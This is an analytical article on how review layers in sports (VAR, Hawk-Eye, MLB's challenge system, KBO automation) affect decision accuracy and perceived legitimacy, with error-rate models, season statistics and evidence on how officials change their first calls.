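# Accuracy and legitimacy in the human review of automated decisions, with evidence from sports replay

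## What is a review layer, and what can it gain or lose?

A review layer consists of the people or machines that can re-examine a decision and change it, and the rules they follow. Professional sports have added several since the 2000s, mostly cameras or video officials that check a human referee's calls. Banks, employers and public agencies that automate their decisions often have a person check the machine. Both kinds of review are meant to catch mistakes, but they can also improve or damage people's opinion of the decision and whoever made it.

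In February 2026 Manchester City were leading Liverpool 2–1 in the last moments of a Premier League football match. Liverpool's goalkeeper had gone upfield to help the attack, and City's Rayan Cherki shot at the empty net from the halfway line. As the ball rolled towards the goal, Liverpool's Dominik Szoboszlai pulled back City's Erling Haaland. The referee, Craig Pawson, saw the foul but let play go on because stopping it would have hurt City. Szoboszlai was about to clear the ball when Haaland pulled his shirt, and the ball crossed the line. Pawson awarded the goal. He had missed Haaland's pull, and a video official, John Brooks, told him about it. Pawson watched the replay, cancelled the goal, gave City a free kick for the first foul and sent Szoboszlai off.

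Howard Webb, who heads professional refereeing in England, said in Sky Sports' *Dominik Szoboszlai and Erling Haaland incident explained* that the officials had ended up in "what is clearly the right place". The analysis in BBC Sport's *'Killjoy'* also judged the intervention correct. The former player Roy Keane enjoyed the whole thing, but Gary Neville, commentating on television, said it "feels so unjust". Another complaint on Sky Sports was that "No one wins", because City lost a goal and Liverpool lost a player for their next match. City's manager, Pep Guardiola, wanted the goal to stand but, according to Associated Press' *Why Cherki's spectacular goal for Man City against Liverpool was disallowed* (2026), added that everything was fine because his team had won.

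It is less clear what the critics were angry about. Sports Illustrated's *Why Man City Had Third Goal vs. Liverpool Controversially Ruled Out* describes viewers who attacked the laws on fouls, which would have required the same ruling if Pawson had spotted the second pull himself. Neville called himself a fan of video review even while complaining. The episode shows that a correct decision can be unpopular, but a few quotations from pundits are not enough to establish whether anyone came away thinking that video officials had less right to intervene.

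### Five choices

Designing a review layer requires five choices. The first is who or what makes the first decision, which stands unless a review changes it. The second is what triggers a review, such as a request from an affected party, an official's choice, or a rule that every case gets a second look. The third is who reviews the decision. The fourth is the standard for reversal, which is how sure the reviewer must be that the first decision was wrong before changing it. The fifth is the remedy, which is what happens after the reviewer finds an error.

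At Liverpool, Pawson made the first decision. The trigger was the routine video check that follows every goal. Pawson was also the reviewer, advised by Brooks, and the standard was a clear and obvious error or a serious incident that the referee had missed. The remedy was to disallow the goal and send off a player, which could not give City back the advantage that Pawson had tried to preserve.

### The rules in each sport

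Football referees punish fouls with free kicks, penalties (close-range shots that only the goalkeeper may block) and cards. A red card or a second yellow removes a player from the match. The *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol*, which the International Football Association Board (IFAB) writes for the whole sport, requires the referee to decide first as if there were no video. The VAR then checks goals, penalties, red cards and cases of mistaken identity, and recommends a review if they find a probable "clear and obvious error" or "serious missed incident". The referee makes the final decision, with no time limit.

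The rules for 2026–27 allow review of slightly more decisions than those in force at Liverpool. IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* (2026) adds red cards that result from a clearly wrong second yellow, and extends mistaken-identity reviews to cases where the real offender plays for the other team. Competitions may also choose to review wrongly awarded corner kicks, provided the officials can correct them immediately. The Premier League adopted the second-yellow review but declined the corner review, as Shaw reported in *Premier League confirms rule changes for 2026-27* (2026). More changes may follow, since IFAB's *Circular 32* records that its members agreed to re-examine the protocol after ten years of use, with the stated aims of efficiency and fairness.

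In tennis, a player who hits the ball outside the lines loses the point. Hawk-Eye review was available at Wimbledon from 2007, according to CNN. Under this system, a line judge made the call, a player could challenge it, and ball-tracking cameras determined the final call. Each player had a challenge quota, a set number of unsuccessful challenges after which they could not challenge again.

Much of elite tennis has since dropped this arrangement. RNZ (2025) reported that cameras now make the line calls directly on the men's ATP Tour and at every Grand Slam tournament except the French Open, which kept its line judges for 2026. Wimbledon made the switch in 2025, which ended line-call challenges there. Since 2026, its players may request video review of an umpire's judgement calls, such as whether a player touched the net or the ball, according to GB News' *Wimbledon breaks tradition with introduction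 of new rules ahead of 2026 tournament*. Lower levels of the game still use the older format. Tennis Canada's *Review Electronic Line Calling Procedures for Players* (2026) gives juniors unlimited reviews on shots that end a point, with no appeal against the result.

A baseball pitcher throws past an opposing batter to a catcher. If the batter does not swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it crossed the strike zone, an invisible area over home plate, and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. Since 2026, the batter, pitcher or catcher in Major League Baseball (MLB) may challenge the call by tapping his cap or helmet within about two seconds. The Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) then uses cameras to determine the correct call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right (MLB, *Everything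 you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System*, 2026).

South Korea's professional league, the Korea Baseball Organization (KBO), went further in 2024. Its tracking system judges every pitch the batter lets pass and sends the result to the umpire's earpiece, and the umpire announces it. The dugouts hear the same signal. If the announcement doesn't match the signal, a club may query it before the next pitch, or within 20 seconds if the pitch ended an inning, according to The Korea Times' *KBO gives clubs in-ear devices* (2024). This is still a review layer, but it covers only the umpire's announcement, not the machine's measurement.

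The table compares these systems with two common forms of human review of automated decisions. Human sign-off requires a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. In an appeal, an affected person asks afterwards for someone to look at the decision again. Both vary a good deal in practice, and some laws give people a right to human review.

| System | First decision | Trigger | Reviewer | Standard for reversal | Remedy |
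|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR (football, 2026–27) | Referee | VAR checks all goals, penalties and red cards; referee opens the review | Referee, on the VAR's advice | Clear and obvious error, or serious missed incident | Referee changes the goal, penalty or card and restarts play |
| Hawk-Eye review (tennis) | Line judge or umpire | Player's challenge, within a quota | Ball-tracking cameras | Measured landing point contradicts the call | New call; the point changes hands or the players replay it |
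| ABS challenge (MLB) | Umpire | Challenge by batter, pitcher or catcher, within a quota | Pitch-tracking cameras | Measured pitch contradicts the call; with no reading, the call stands | Ball becomes strike or the reverse; umpires settle any effect on runners |
| Full automation (KBO) | Machine, through the umpire's voice | Query from a dugout, or an ABS official who notices a mismatch | Umpire, with the ABS official | Announced call differs from the machine's | Umpire corrects the announcement |
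| Human sign-off | Machine | Rule that covers every case | Employee or official | Often the reviewer's own judgement | Approval, change or refusal before the decision takes effect |
| Appeal | Machine | Request by the affected person | Employee, official or panel | Set by the organisation or by law | Changed decision, sometimes after the harm |

In most of the sports rows, a person makes the first decision. A machine then corrects it in tennis and MLB, while in football video helps the same person reconsider. In the rows on automated decisions, which cover sign-off and appeals, a machine decides first and a person corrects it. Korean baseball is the only sport in the table that also starts with a machine's ruling.

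In a challenge under MLB's automated ball-strike (ABS) system, the algorithm reviews the umpire's call and has final authority. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) points out that most scholarship on oversight assumes a human has that authority. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise contrasts the system with the usual research subject, software that advises a person who keeps the final say. The difference affects what a reviewer can add. A camera system can measure the pitch more finely than the umpire's eye can, but a loan officer who checks a credit model may have no better instrument than the model, and perhaps less information.

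### Accuracy, legitimacy and their neighbours

Accuracy here means the share of all decisions that are right once any review is over, and the final error rate is the share that are still wrong. The overturn rate, by contrast, is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. Lee and colleagues counted 8,447 ABS challenges between opening day and 24 August 2026, of which 53.6% succeeded. That figure doesn't measure how accurate the calls were overall, because players let many wrong calls go unchallenged.

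Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that others should accept its decisions. A league could gain accuracy by having a machine call every pitch and still find that players think the job belongs to an umpire. Wang and colleagues report that in a 2024 MLB survey, only 8% of players and coaches wanted full automation. Perceived legitimacy can concern a single ruling, as in Neville's complaint, or the institution behind it. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) distinguish the two but argue that a company's perceived legitimacy depends partly on how people see its individual decisions.

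Normative legitimacy is whether the decision-maker actually has that right, whatever people believe. Suppose a lender opens an appeals desk whose staff never change a decision. The desk may raise the lender's perceived legitimacy among customers who do not know this, but it does nothing to justify the lender's power over them. Martin and Waldman measure perceptions, and they deny that adopting any particular procedure makes automated decisions legitimate in a democratic society.

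Trust is the expectation that a decision-maker will do the job competently and honestly next time. A properly appointed referee still has the right to run Saturday's match after a month of bad mistakes, though few supporters will trust him to run it well. Acceptance is the act of going along with the result. A tennis player who doubts the cameras will usually still play the next point, because the rules allow nothing else. The player accepts the call without trusting the cameras, and an observer who counted only protests would miss the doubt.

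Consent is agreement to the procedure itself by the people it binds. A person who is refused credit by software and does not contest it has accepted the result, but may never have agreed to let software decide, or even known that it did. Sports leagues can come closer to getting consent. The presidents of all ten Korean clubs attended the board meeting that adopted ABS, The Korea Times (2023) reported, and the committee that approved MLB's version included player representatives, some of whom voted for it. Even this was consent through delegates, since nobody asked each pitcher and spectators had no vote.

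### Four possible outcomes

A new review layer may or may not raise accuracy, and it may raise or lower perceived legitimacy. A more accurate system that people respect less is therefore only one of four possible outcomes.

Baseball's challenge system appears to have improved both accuracy and legitimacy. It had corrected 4,525 calls by late August 2026, and 72% of the fans MLB surveyed during the 2025 trial said it improved their experience. However, fans can enjoy a game more without believing that its officials have the right to decide calls.

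Critics of VAR suspect that football has gained accuracy and lost legitimacy. Research on courts and police gives mixed support for this. In the studies that Martin and Waldman review, people who disagreed with a court's ruling tended to attribute it to politics and to regard the court as less legitimate. Yet in Tom Tyler's work on legal authority, people were still willing to comply with decisions that went against them if they thought the process was fair. If legitimacy depends mainly on the result, each correct reversal will make VAR less legitimate to the supporters it hurts. If it depends more on the process, a review that people consider fair should lose little legitimacy, and the complaints about VAR would suggest a problem with how officials conduct it.

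Legitimacy can also rise with no gain in accuracy. Martin and Waldman asked people to judge short written scenarios and found that the offer of an appeal made automated decisions with bad outcomes seem more legitimate, even though the cases were hypothetical and no appeal corrected anything. In football, a referee does not normally need to watch the replay of a factual matter such as where a foul took place, but the rule-making body, IFAB, permits it if it will help to "sell" the decision, even though the ruling would be the same either way. Whether such a display is harmless depends on whether anyone has checked the decision, as the VAR does by examining the footage and the lender's idle appeals desk does not.

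In the remaining case, a review leaves the error in place and also damages the officials. On 14 April 2024, a few weeks into Korea's first automated season, the umpire Moon Seong-hoon missed a correct "strike" signal from the machine. The tablet in the dugout showed the strike only after a delay, so the NC Dinos' manager protested late. The umpires gathered to discuss it, but instead of correcting the call they tried to hide the mistake. A broadcast microphone picked up the crew chief telling Moon to pretend that he had heard "ball". The Korea Times reported that the league fired the crew chief, suspended two other umpires for three months without pay, and only then gave the dugouts their own earpieces.

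## How many errors does review remove?

A review layer removes an error only when somebody sends a wrong decision to the reviewer and the reviewer puts it right. It creates an error when the reviewer reverses a decision that was right. The final error rate depends on both:

final error rate = e(1 − a·s) + (1 − e)·b·f

The share of first decisions that are wrong is *e*. Reviewers examine a share *a* of the wrong decisions and correct a share *s* of those they examine. They also examine a share *b* of the right decisions and wrongly reverse a share *f* of those. As a share of all decisions, the original errors that remain are therefore *e*(1 − *a*·*s*), and the new errors are (1 − *e*)·*b*·*f*.

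### A worked example

Suppose a league's officials make 10,000 decisions and get 5% of them wrong. Players ask for a review of 40% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones. Of the decisions reviewed, the reviewer corrects 90% of the wrong ones and reverses 10% of the right ones.

| First decision | Reviewed and changed | Reviewed and kept | Never reviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 180 | 20 | 300 | 500 |
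| Right | 19 | 171 | 9,310 | 9,500 |

The officials made 500 errors. The reviewer corrected 180 of them but added 19 new ones, leaving 339 errors and raising accuracy from 95% to 96.6%.

Of the 320 original errors that survive, 300 never reached the reviewer, so even a perfect reviewer would leave them in place. If players instead contested 60% of the wrong decisions, the same imperfect reviewer would reduce the total to 249.

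In this example, officials get 95% of calls right and review corrects 36% of their mistakes. The overturn rate is 199 out of 390, or about 51%, which measures neither how often officials are wrong nor what share of their errors review fixes. If players asked for a tenth as many reviews of both correct and incorrect calls, the overturn rate would stay at 51%, but review would remove a net total of about 16 errors instead of 161.

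### When review makes things worse

Review raises the final error rate when wrong reversals outnumber corrections, which happens when (1 − e)·b·f is greater than e·a·s. Solving for e gives the condition

e < b·f / (a·s + b·f)

With the numbers above, the threshold is about 0.55%. Officials who made 50 errors in 10,000 decisions would be below it, and the reviewer would correct 18 of those errors but create about 20 new ones. A reviewer who improves a mediocre official's accuracy can therefore, with the same skill, reduce the accuracy of a very good one.

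The number of errors removed also depends on what triggers a review. In the example, a wrong decision is 20 times as likely as a right one to be reviewed, because players mostly contest calls that look wrong to them. Suppose instead that a rule sends all 10,000 decisions to the same reviewer, as human sign-off does. The reviewer corrects 450 of the 500 errors but also reverses 950 right decisions, so the total number of errors doubles to 1,000. To reduce errors under that rule, the reviewer would have to wrongly reverse fewer than 4.7% of the right decisions.

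The formula counts every error equally, although a wrong penalty can decide a football match and a wrong throw-in seldom does. It also treats e as fixed, but officials who expect a review may make different initial calls, as tennis officials did after Hawk-Eye review was introduced.

### Baseball's first season

The formula is simpler for MLB's challenge system because the reviewer is also the standard of correctness. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* defines the strike zone as 17 inches wide, with its top at 53.5% of the player's height and its bottom at 27%. Hawk-Eye cameras measure the ball as it passes the middle of home plate. If the correct call is whatever the cameras report, every reviewed call ends up correct, so s is 100%, f is zero, and the final error rate is e(1 − a). If the cameras mismeasured a pitch, these statistics would not show the error.

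Players challenged 10,557 calls in the 2026 regular season, and the system overturned 5,686 of them, or 54%, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). The rate changed little during the year, from 51% after the first 1,228 challenges to 53.6% in Lee and colleagues' late-August count.

Although the overturn rate is steady, it is not a good measure of umpiring. Catchers won 59% of their challenges and pitchers only 40%, although both challenge pitches that the umpire has called balls. The difference probably comes from the players' view of the pitch and their judgement about when to challenge. Success rates also differ by inning. In Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which covers the season to mid-June, teams that still had both challenges won 60% of their challenges in the first inning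 and 36% in the ninth. Players may take more chances late in the game because an unused challenge is worthless once the game ends, which is a more plausible explanation than umpires improving that much in one evening.

Calculating a final error rate from the 5,686 corrections requires knowing how many wrong calls umpires made and what share of them players challenged. Lee and colleagues partly answer both questions. In 2026, umpires' original calls were wrong on about a fifth of pitches within three inches of an edge of the zone, excluding those near the corners. These are the hardest pitches to judge, so the error rate for all pitches must be much lower.

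The researchers also looked at calls that missed by one to three inches when the affected team still had a challenge. Batting teams challenged roughly 19% to 30% of these calls, depending on the size of the miss, and fielding teams challenged 31% to 65%. The 40% challenge rate in the worked example is within the range for fielding teams. If teams challenged 40% of all wrong calls, even a reviewer that never erred would leave 60% of them uncorrected.

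Corrections also differ in value. Over the season, Cincinnati gained a net 16.8 runs through challenges and Cleveland lost 13.4, according to Baseball Savant estimates cited by the Associated Press. Both teams had the same cameras and the same challenge quota, so a system that corrects errors for everyone can still help some teams more than others.

### Cricket's margin

Cricket's Decision Review System also lets teams challenge an umpire, but it gives more weight to the original call. Many reviews concern the leg before wicket rule. Under this rule, with some conditions, a batter is out if the ball hits his leg and would otherwise have hit the stumps, the three posts behind him. Nobody can measure where the ball would have gone, so ball-tracking software predicts its path. An off-field official, the third umpire, then applies the result.

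If the software predicts that the ball would only have clipped the stumps, the on-field ruling usually stands, so opposite rulings on identical balls could both stand. A cricket overturn rate leaves out these disagreements. It therefore understates how often the software and the umpire disagreed, and it can't be compared directly with baseball's 54%.

### The Premier League's panel

Video cannot settle whether a tackle in football was a foul. Since 2022–23 the Premier League has put such questions to its Key Match Incidents Panel, which has five members: three former players or coaches, one representative of the league and one of the body that runs refereeing. BBC Sport reported that the clubs created the panel so that referees would no longer control the statistics on their own performance.

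According to the Premier League, the league and the refereeing body agree on a list of incidents from each round of matches, mainly goals, penalties and red cards. The panellists receive video clips in advance, then meet to discuss them. They vote first on whether the referee's decision was correct. If a majority thinks it was wrong, they vote on whether the error was clear and obvious enough for the VAR to step in. The panel can therefore find that the referee was wrong and that the VAR was right to leave the decision alone.

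The Premier League's *'Other leagues in the world look up to our referees'* (2025) gives the panel's results for the first 23 rounds of two seasons. In 2023–24, the referees and their assistants got 85% of key decisions right, and 96% were right after VAR. In 2024–25, the figures were 86% and 96%. The Premier League reported 84% and 96% for the first two rounds of 2026–27, but those figures cover only 56 incidents. Early figures can change during a season. The Premier League reported an on-field rate of 89% after 11 rounds of 2024–25, and it had fallen to 86% by round 25.

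These percentages compare the same incidents before and after video review. They don't compare football with and without VAR, because the panel began three seasons after the league adopted VAR in 2019–20. They also leave out the hundreds of routine decisions a referee makes in each match.

The accuracy figure after VAR also seems too high. In the second round of 2026–27, the panel considered 21 incidents and found 76% of the on-field decisions correct, so five were wrong. VAR corrected two, which should leave three. Yet the league put accuracy after VAR at 90%, which would mean only two errors in 21. The most likely explanation is that the league counts some refereeing mistakes as correct outcomes if the panel thinks they were not clear enough for VAR to correct.

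### A stricter count for 2025–26

BBC Sport saw the panel's judgements for the whole of 2025–26 and listed every mistake, which makes a stricter count possible. VAR led to 105 changed decisions, three of them wrongly. If the panel accepted the rest, review corrected 102 errors. Many others survived:

- VAR failed to intervene in 20 cases where the panel thought it should have.
- Referees watched the replay and wrongly kept their original decision in two cases.
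- The panel found 29 errors that fell short of the standard for VAR.
- Referees made 12 mistakes over second yellow cards, which VAR could not review that season.

In total, 165 first decisions were wrong, and review corrected 62% of them. It left 63 uncorrected and wrongly reversed three correct ones, so 66 errors remained, or roughly one every six matches. The total number of errors fell by 60%, compared with about a third in the worked example.

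VAR's overturn rate is also far higher than baseball's. Its officials recommended 109 changes in 2025–26, and referees accepted 105 of them, or 96%. The VAR studies the footage before recommending a change, whereas a catcher has about two seconds to decide and no replay. The VAR's screening prevents more wrong reversals than the referee's check at the monitor does. Only five of the 109 recommendations concerned decisions that the panel thought were right, and referees changed three of those five. This is a tiny sample, but it suggests that a referee at the monitor may not be much of a safeguard against bad advice.

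BBC Sport's figures for four seasons show fewer VAR errors than when the panel began, with a setback in the latest season:

| Season | Decisions changed | Missed interventions | Wrong interventions | Advice wrongly rejected | Total VAR errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 116 | 27 | 11 | 0 | 38 |
| 2023–24 | 110 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 31 |
| 2024–25 | 108 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| 2025–26 | 105 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 25 |

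The rise from 18 to 25 looks smaller when the count includes errors that VAR did not or could not review. By that count, the panel found 61 uncorrected mistakes in 2024–25 and 66 in 2025–26. A fall in mistakes over second yellow cards, from 15 to 12, offset part of the increase.

### A vote is not a measurement

Even the season's total of 25 depends on some narrow votes. In eight of the 20 missed interventions, the panel voted only 3–2 that VAR should have intervened. One was a possible penalty for Manchester City at Newcastle, where the panel also split 3–2 on whether the referee had made a mistake. If one panellist in the majority had switched sides in each of those eight cases, the total would have been 17, one fewer than the year before, so the apparent decline in VAR's performance depends on a few individual votes. In five of the 20, the panel was unanimous that VAR should have intervened.

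A tracking camera makes errors, but it applies the same definition to every pitch. Some football decisions can be judged almost as uniformly. An attacker is offside if he is too far forward when a teammate plays the ball, and officials can check his position with lines drawn on the video. Tony Scholes, the Premier League's chief football officer, said in February 2025 that factual offside decisions had been 100% accurate after VAR that season. As in baseball, the technology used to review the decision also largely defines the right answer.

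One incident can involve both kinds of question. In September 2026 Erling Haaland scored for Manchester City against Manchester United, and an assistant referee ruled him offside. The VAR's lines put Haaland onside, and the goal stood. But his teammate Enzo Fernández had been in an offside position and had dived at the cross without touching it. Lines and sensors could establish where Fernández was and whether he touched the ball, but not whether his dive had affected the defenders, which would also have made his offside position an offence. Defector's *The Premier League Has Its First VAR Disaster Of The Season* (2026) argued that it obviously had, and criticised the VAR for not sending the referee to his monitor to decide.

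The panel applies the laws of the game, but it also takes into account the league's guidance on how it wants matches refereed, including its preference for a high threshold before VAR steps in. If the league raised that threshold, the panel would count fewer missed interventions as VAR errors, even though the same wrong decisions would stand.

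## How does the prospect of review change the first decision?

People who know a reviewer may reverse their decisions have a reason to decide differently. Much of the theory about this comes from the economics of courts, where the losing party can appeal and a higher court can overturn the judge.

Shavell (2006) argued in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of appeal improves decisions by discouraging judges from straying too far from good rulings. If judges can tell which rulings a losing party would appeal, they will avoid making them, and the public gets better rulings without paying for many appeals. An appeals court that hears few cases may therefore still have a large effect.

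The threat of review makes judges more careful if they worry about their reputation. A judge who mainly wants the parties to get the right result may instead take less care, expecting the higher court to fix any mistakes. Feess and Sarel attribute this argument to a 2014 paper by Chopard and colleagues, and compare the effect to paying less attention to spelling because auto-correct will catch the errors.

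Review can also change which mistakes people make. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) models a judge who has no preference between the parties but strongly dislikes being overturned. The judge ends up favouring the party with more resources, presumably because that party can better afford to appeal.

The same thing can happen with a line call in tennis. Suppose a line judge thinks that a ball was out with probability p. A wrong "in" call would cost her A in trouble and embarrassment, and a wrong "out" call would cost her B. Calling the ball in has an expected cost of p·A, and calling it out has an expected cost of (1 − p)·B. She does best to call it out only when

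p > B / (A + B)

If the two mistakes are equally unpleasant, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong "out" call becomes one and a half times as unpleasant as a wrong "in" call, the threshold rises to 60%, and a ball that she thinks is 55% likely to be out now gets an "in" call. She sees the ball as well as before, but she makes more wrong "in" calls and fewer wrong "out" calls.

Long before players could challenge calls, baseball umpires tended to avoid calling a third strike or a fourth ball, either of which would end the batter's turn. Green and Daniels, in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, analysed over a million pitches from 2009 to 2011. When a batter already had two strikes, the probability of a called strike fell by as much as 19 percentage points in the corners of the strike zone. When a batter had three balls, umpires called strikes over a larger area.

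Officials also have limited attention. Dankelson (2021) describes research by James Archsmith and colleagues on more than 26,000 games, which found that umpires use up their attention as a game goes on and save more of it for higher-stakes calls. If review makes officials concentrate harder on some decisions, they may have less attention left for others.

### Tennis before and after challenges

Tennis is an unusually good test of these theories because Hawk-Eye cameras were already recording where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls there. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) studied 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, 109 from seven tournaments without review and 589 from 28 tournaments with it. They treated the Hawk-Eye readings as the truth for every close ball, including those that nobody challenged.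 Hawk-Eye's makers report an average error of 3.6 mm.

The camera records did not include the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred them from where the ball landed and who won the point. If a player hit the ball out and still won the point, the officials must have called it in. If every shot in a rally landed in and the player who hit the last one lost the point, an official must have called a good ball out. For matches with review, the researchers matched records of challenges to points to recover the calls that Hawk-Eye had overturned. They checked video of 43 matches with 144 challenges and found that they had matched 136 of the challenges to the right point.

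Officials called more close balls in when their calls could be reviewed. Without review, they wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjustment for ball speed, the score and the type of match. The rate of wrong "out" calls on balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line was 4.1 points lower.

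On its own, the 4.1-point fall could easily be due to chance. Comparing the two sides of the line gives firmer evidence of a shift. The change in errors just outside the line exceeded the average change in the first 40 mm inside it by 14.5 points. A gap that large would be unlikely if review had made no difference (p = 0.034).

The researchers found no evidence that officials became less accurate overall because the cameras would catch their mistakes. Without review, officials' first calls were wrong for 13.6% of all balls within 100 mm of the line. With review, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. For shots after the serve, the error rate was 2.3 points lower with review.

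For serves, however, the overall error rate barely changed. The rate for serves that landed within 20 mm of the line rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%, while the rate for those that landed between 20 and 100 mm away fell by 1.7 points. Accuracy on the hardest calls can therefore fall even when average accuracy holds steady. Serves averaged 150 km/h, against 83 km/h for other shots, and extra attention may help only when an official has enough time to see the ball properly.

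### A rally that cannot resume

The two mistakes have different remedies. If officials wrongly call a ball in during a rally, a player who successfully challenges the call normally wins the point. A wrong out call stops the rally. Hawk-Eye can show that the ball was in, but play cannot restart with the players in the same positions and the ball at the same speed. The chair umpire, who runs the match, has to decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either award the point or order a replay. Players can dispute that decision too, and someone who was about to win the rally may have to play the point again.

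Almog and colleagues suggest that officials leaned towards "in" to avoid this second decision. The lean is more surprising given the correction rates: within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls but only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. Officials who wanted only to be overturned less often should have leaned towards "out". If they cared only about reversals, an overturned "out" call would have to bother them about 1.6 times as much as an overturned "in" call before leaning towards "in" made sense.

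Officials also reacted to reversals during a match. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, they became more likely to call later close balls in, and after it overturned an "in" call, they became less likely to. The reaction to an overturned "out" call was larger, by 8.9 percentage points per reversal. This fits the idea that stopping a rally wrongly is the more painful mistake, but players choose what to challenge, so reversals are not random. When the researchers compared each reaction with the effect of an unsuccessful challenge to the same type of call, the difference in size between the two reactions was no longer clear.

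Officials may instead have learned from the screen that they had been calling too many good balls out. The raw counts for balls within 100 mm of the line fit this explanation as well. Without review, officials made 217 wrong "out" calls and 147 wrong "in" calls. With review, they made 890 and 879, almost an even split. Officials would have shifted in this direction whether they were correcting a bias or avoiding arguments, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. A leading official from the period told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

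Football has a similar asymmetry. IFAB allows the VAR to review a referee's decision to let play continue after a possible offence, but if the referee wrongly stops an attack, a video review cannot restore it. A referee who is unsure therefore has a reason to let play continue, even though the protocol requires referees to decide as if there were no video.

### How far the tennis evidence goes

Nearly all the matches without review took place before those with it, so the difference between them could partly reflect other changes in officiating during those years. The researchers also did not know which officials worked which matches. When they looked only at events observed both with and without review, the 14.5-point gap between the two sides of the line shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.152). A shift towards "in" is still the most likely reading of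 the data, but its size is uncertain.

Television had sometimes shown Hawk-Eye replays before players were allowed to challenge calls, so officials already risked public criticism. Review added the risk of being overruled immediately in front of the crowd. The study cannot show whether officials would have reacted the same way to a human reviewer, or to a machine that made mistakes they could point to.

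### What is review worth if people adapt?

An organisation thinking of buying a review system might take the errors its staff make now and estimate how many the system would correct. Almog and colleagues show how this can mislead. For each type of error, let E₀ be the share of first decisions that are wrong without review and E₁ the share that are wrong with it. Let η be the fraction of those errors that review corrects, which is *a*·*s* in the error formula. An error that stands costs w, and putting one right costs k. Before subtracting the price of the system, the two ways of valuing it, each added up over both types of error, are

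value if people don't adapt = η·E₀·(w − k)

value if they do = E₀·w − E₁·[(1 − η)·w + η·k]

The first calculation counts only corrections. The second compares the loss from all errors before review with the loss from the errors and repairs that remain once people have adapted. The table gives the tennis figures per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line. Small differences are due to rounding.

| | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls | Both |
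|---|---|---|---|
| First-call errors without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.88 |
| First-call errors with review | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.47 |
| Errors corrected by review | 2.09 | 1.35 | 3.45 |
| Errors left after review | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

If officials had kept making the same first calls, review would have corrected 3.68 errors and left 10.20. With the calls they actually made, review corrected fewer errors but left only 9.02, because officials made fewer to begin with. If all errors are equally harmful and correcting them has no drawbacks, the benefit of review is about 32% larger than it appears if we assume unchanged first calls.

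That bonus depends largely on a 1.4-point fall in first-call errors, which is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for differences between the matches, so the method is more useful than the exact percentage.

The simple calculation can also overstate the value of review. Officials made more wrong "in" calls with review. If each of those costs more than about four times as much as a wrong "out" call, this change in behaviour makes review less valuable. The researchers' example uses Hawk-Eye's reported price of up to $50,000 per court per week and assumes 625 close calls in that week. An organisation that loses $400 from each wrong "out" call and $4,000 from each wrong "in" call would buy the system based on the simple calculation, but would lose money on it because of how officials respond to review.

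If the burden of correcting an error is as great as the harm of leaving it alone, correcting it brings no net benefit, and review is worthwhile only if it leads people to make fewer mistakes in their first decisions.

### Where baseball umpires draw the line

Lee and colleagues looked for similar changes in 4,114,256 pitches on which MLB umpires called a ball or a strike between 2015 and August 2026. They separated where an umpire places the edge of the strike zone from how sharply he applies it. In simplified form, their model is

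probability of a strike call = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + α)/σ))

Here d is how far inside a fixed reference edge the pitch passed, in inches, with negative values for pitches outside it. The umpire's boundary, where he is equally likely to call a ball or a strike, lies α inches outside the reference edge. σ measures how gradually his calls change around that boundary. If σ is one inch, he calls a strike on 73% of pitches an inch inside his boundary and 27% of pitches an inch outside it. If σ is half an inch, the figures are 88% and 12%. A small σ means that he applies his boundary consistently, even if it is in the wrong place.

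To compare seasons, the researchers measured every season against the 2026 automated zone and restored the calls that the system had overturned. They then projected the 2015 to 2025 trend to 2026. In 2026, umpires' boundaries at the bottom and on both sides of the zone were further in than the trend predicted, but the top boundary was not. Sharpness stayed close to its trend.

The effect on strike calls was large. From 2015 to 2025, umpires called strikes on an average of 41.9% of four-seam fastballs that were near an edge but outside the zone. In 2026, they did so on 25.0%. They called balls on about 15% of those near an edge but inside the zone in both periods. Across the six pitch types studied, wrong strike calls fell by 33% to 51%. For changeups, a slower pitch, wrong strike calls halved but wrong ball calls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

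It is hard to know how much of this came from the prospect of review, because MLB redefined the strike zone in the same season. Some pitches from earlier years that are counted as wrong strikes may have been acceptable under the zone umpires used then. The researchers adjust for changes in the official edges when they estimate the boundary, but they cannot separate the effects of the new definition from those of the challenge system.

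If anything, players' challenges gave umpires who wanted to avoid reversals a reason to call more strikes, because fielding teams contest wrongly called balls more often than batting teams contest wrongly called strikes. Umpires called fewer strikes, which suggests that the new strike zone explains much of the shift. Fear of reversal may still matter within a game. Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Constantine Michopoulos and colleagues, *Avoiding Being Caught*, as evidence that uneven pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds.

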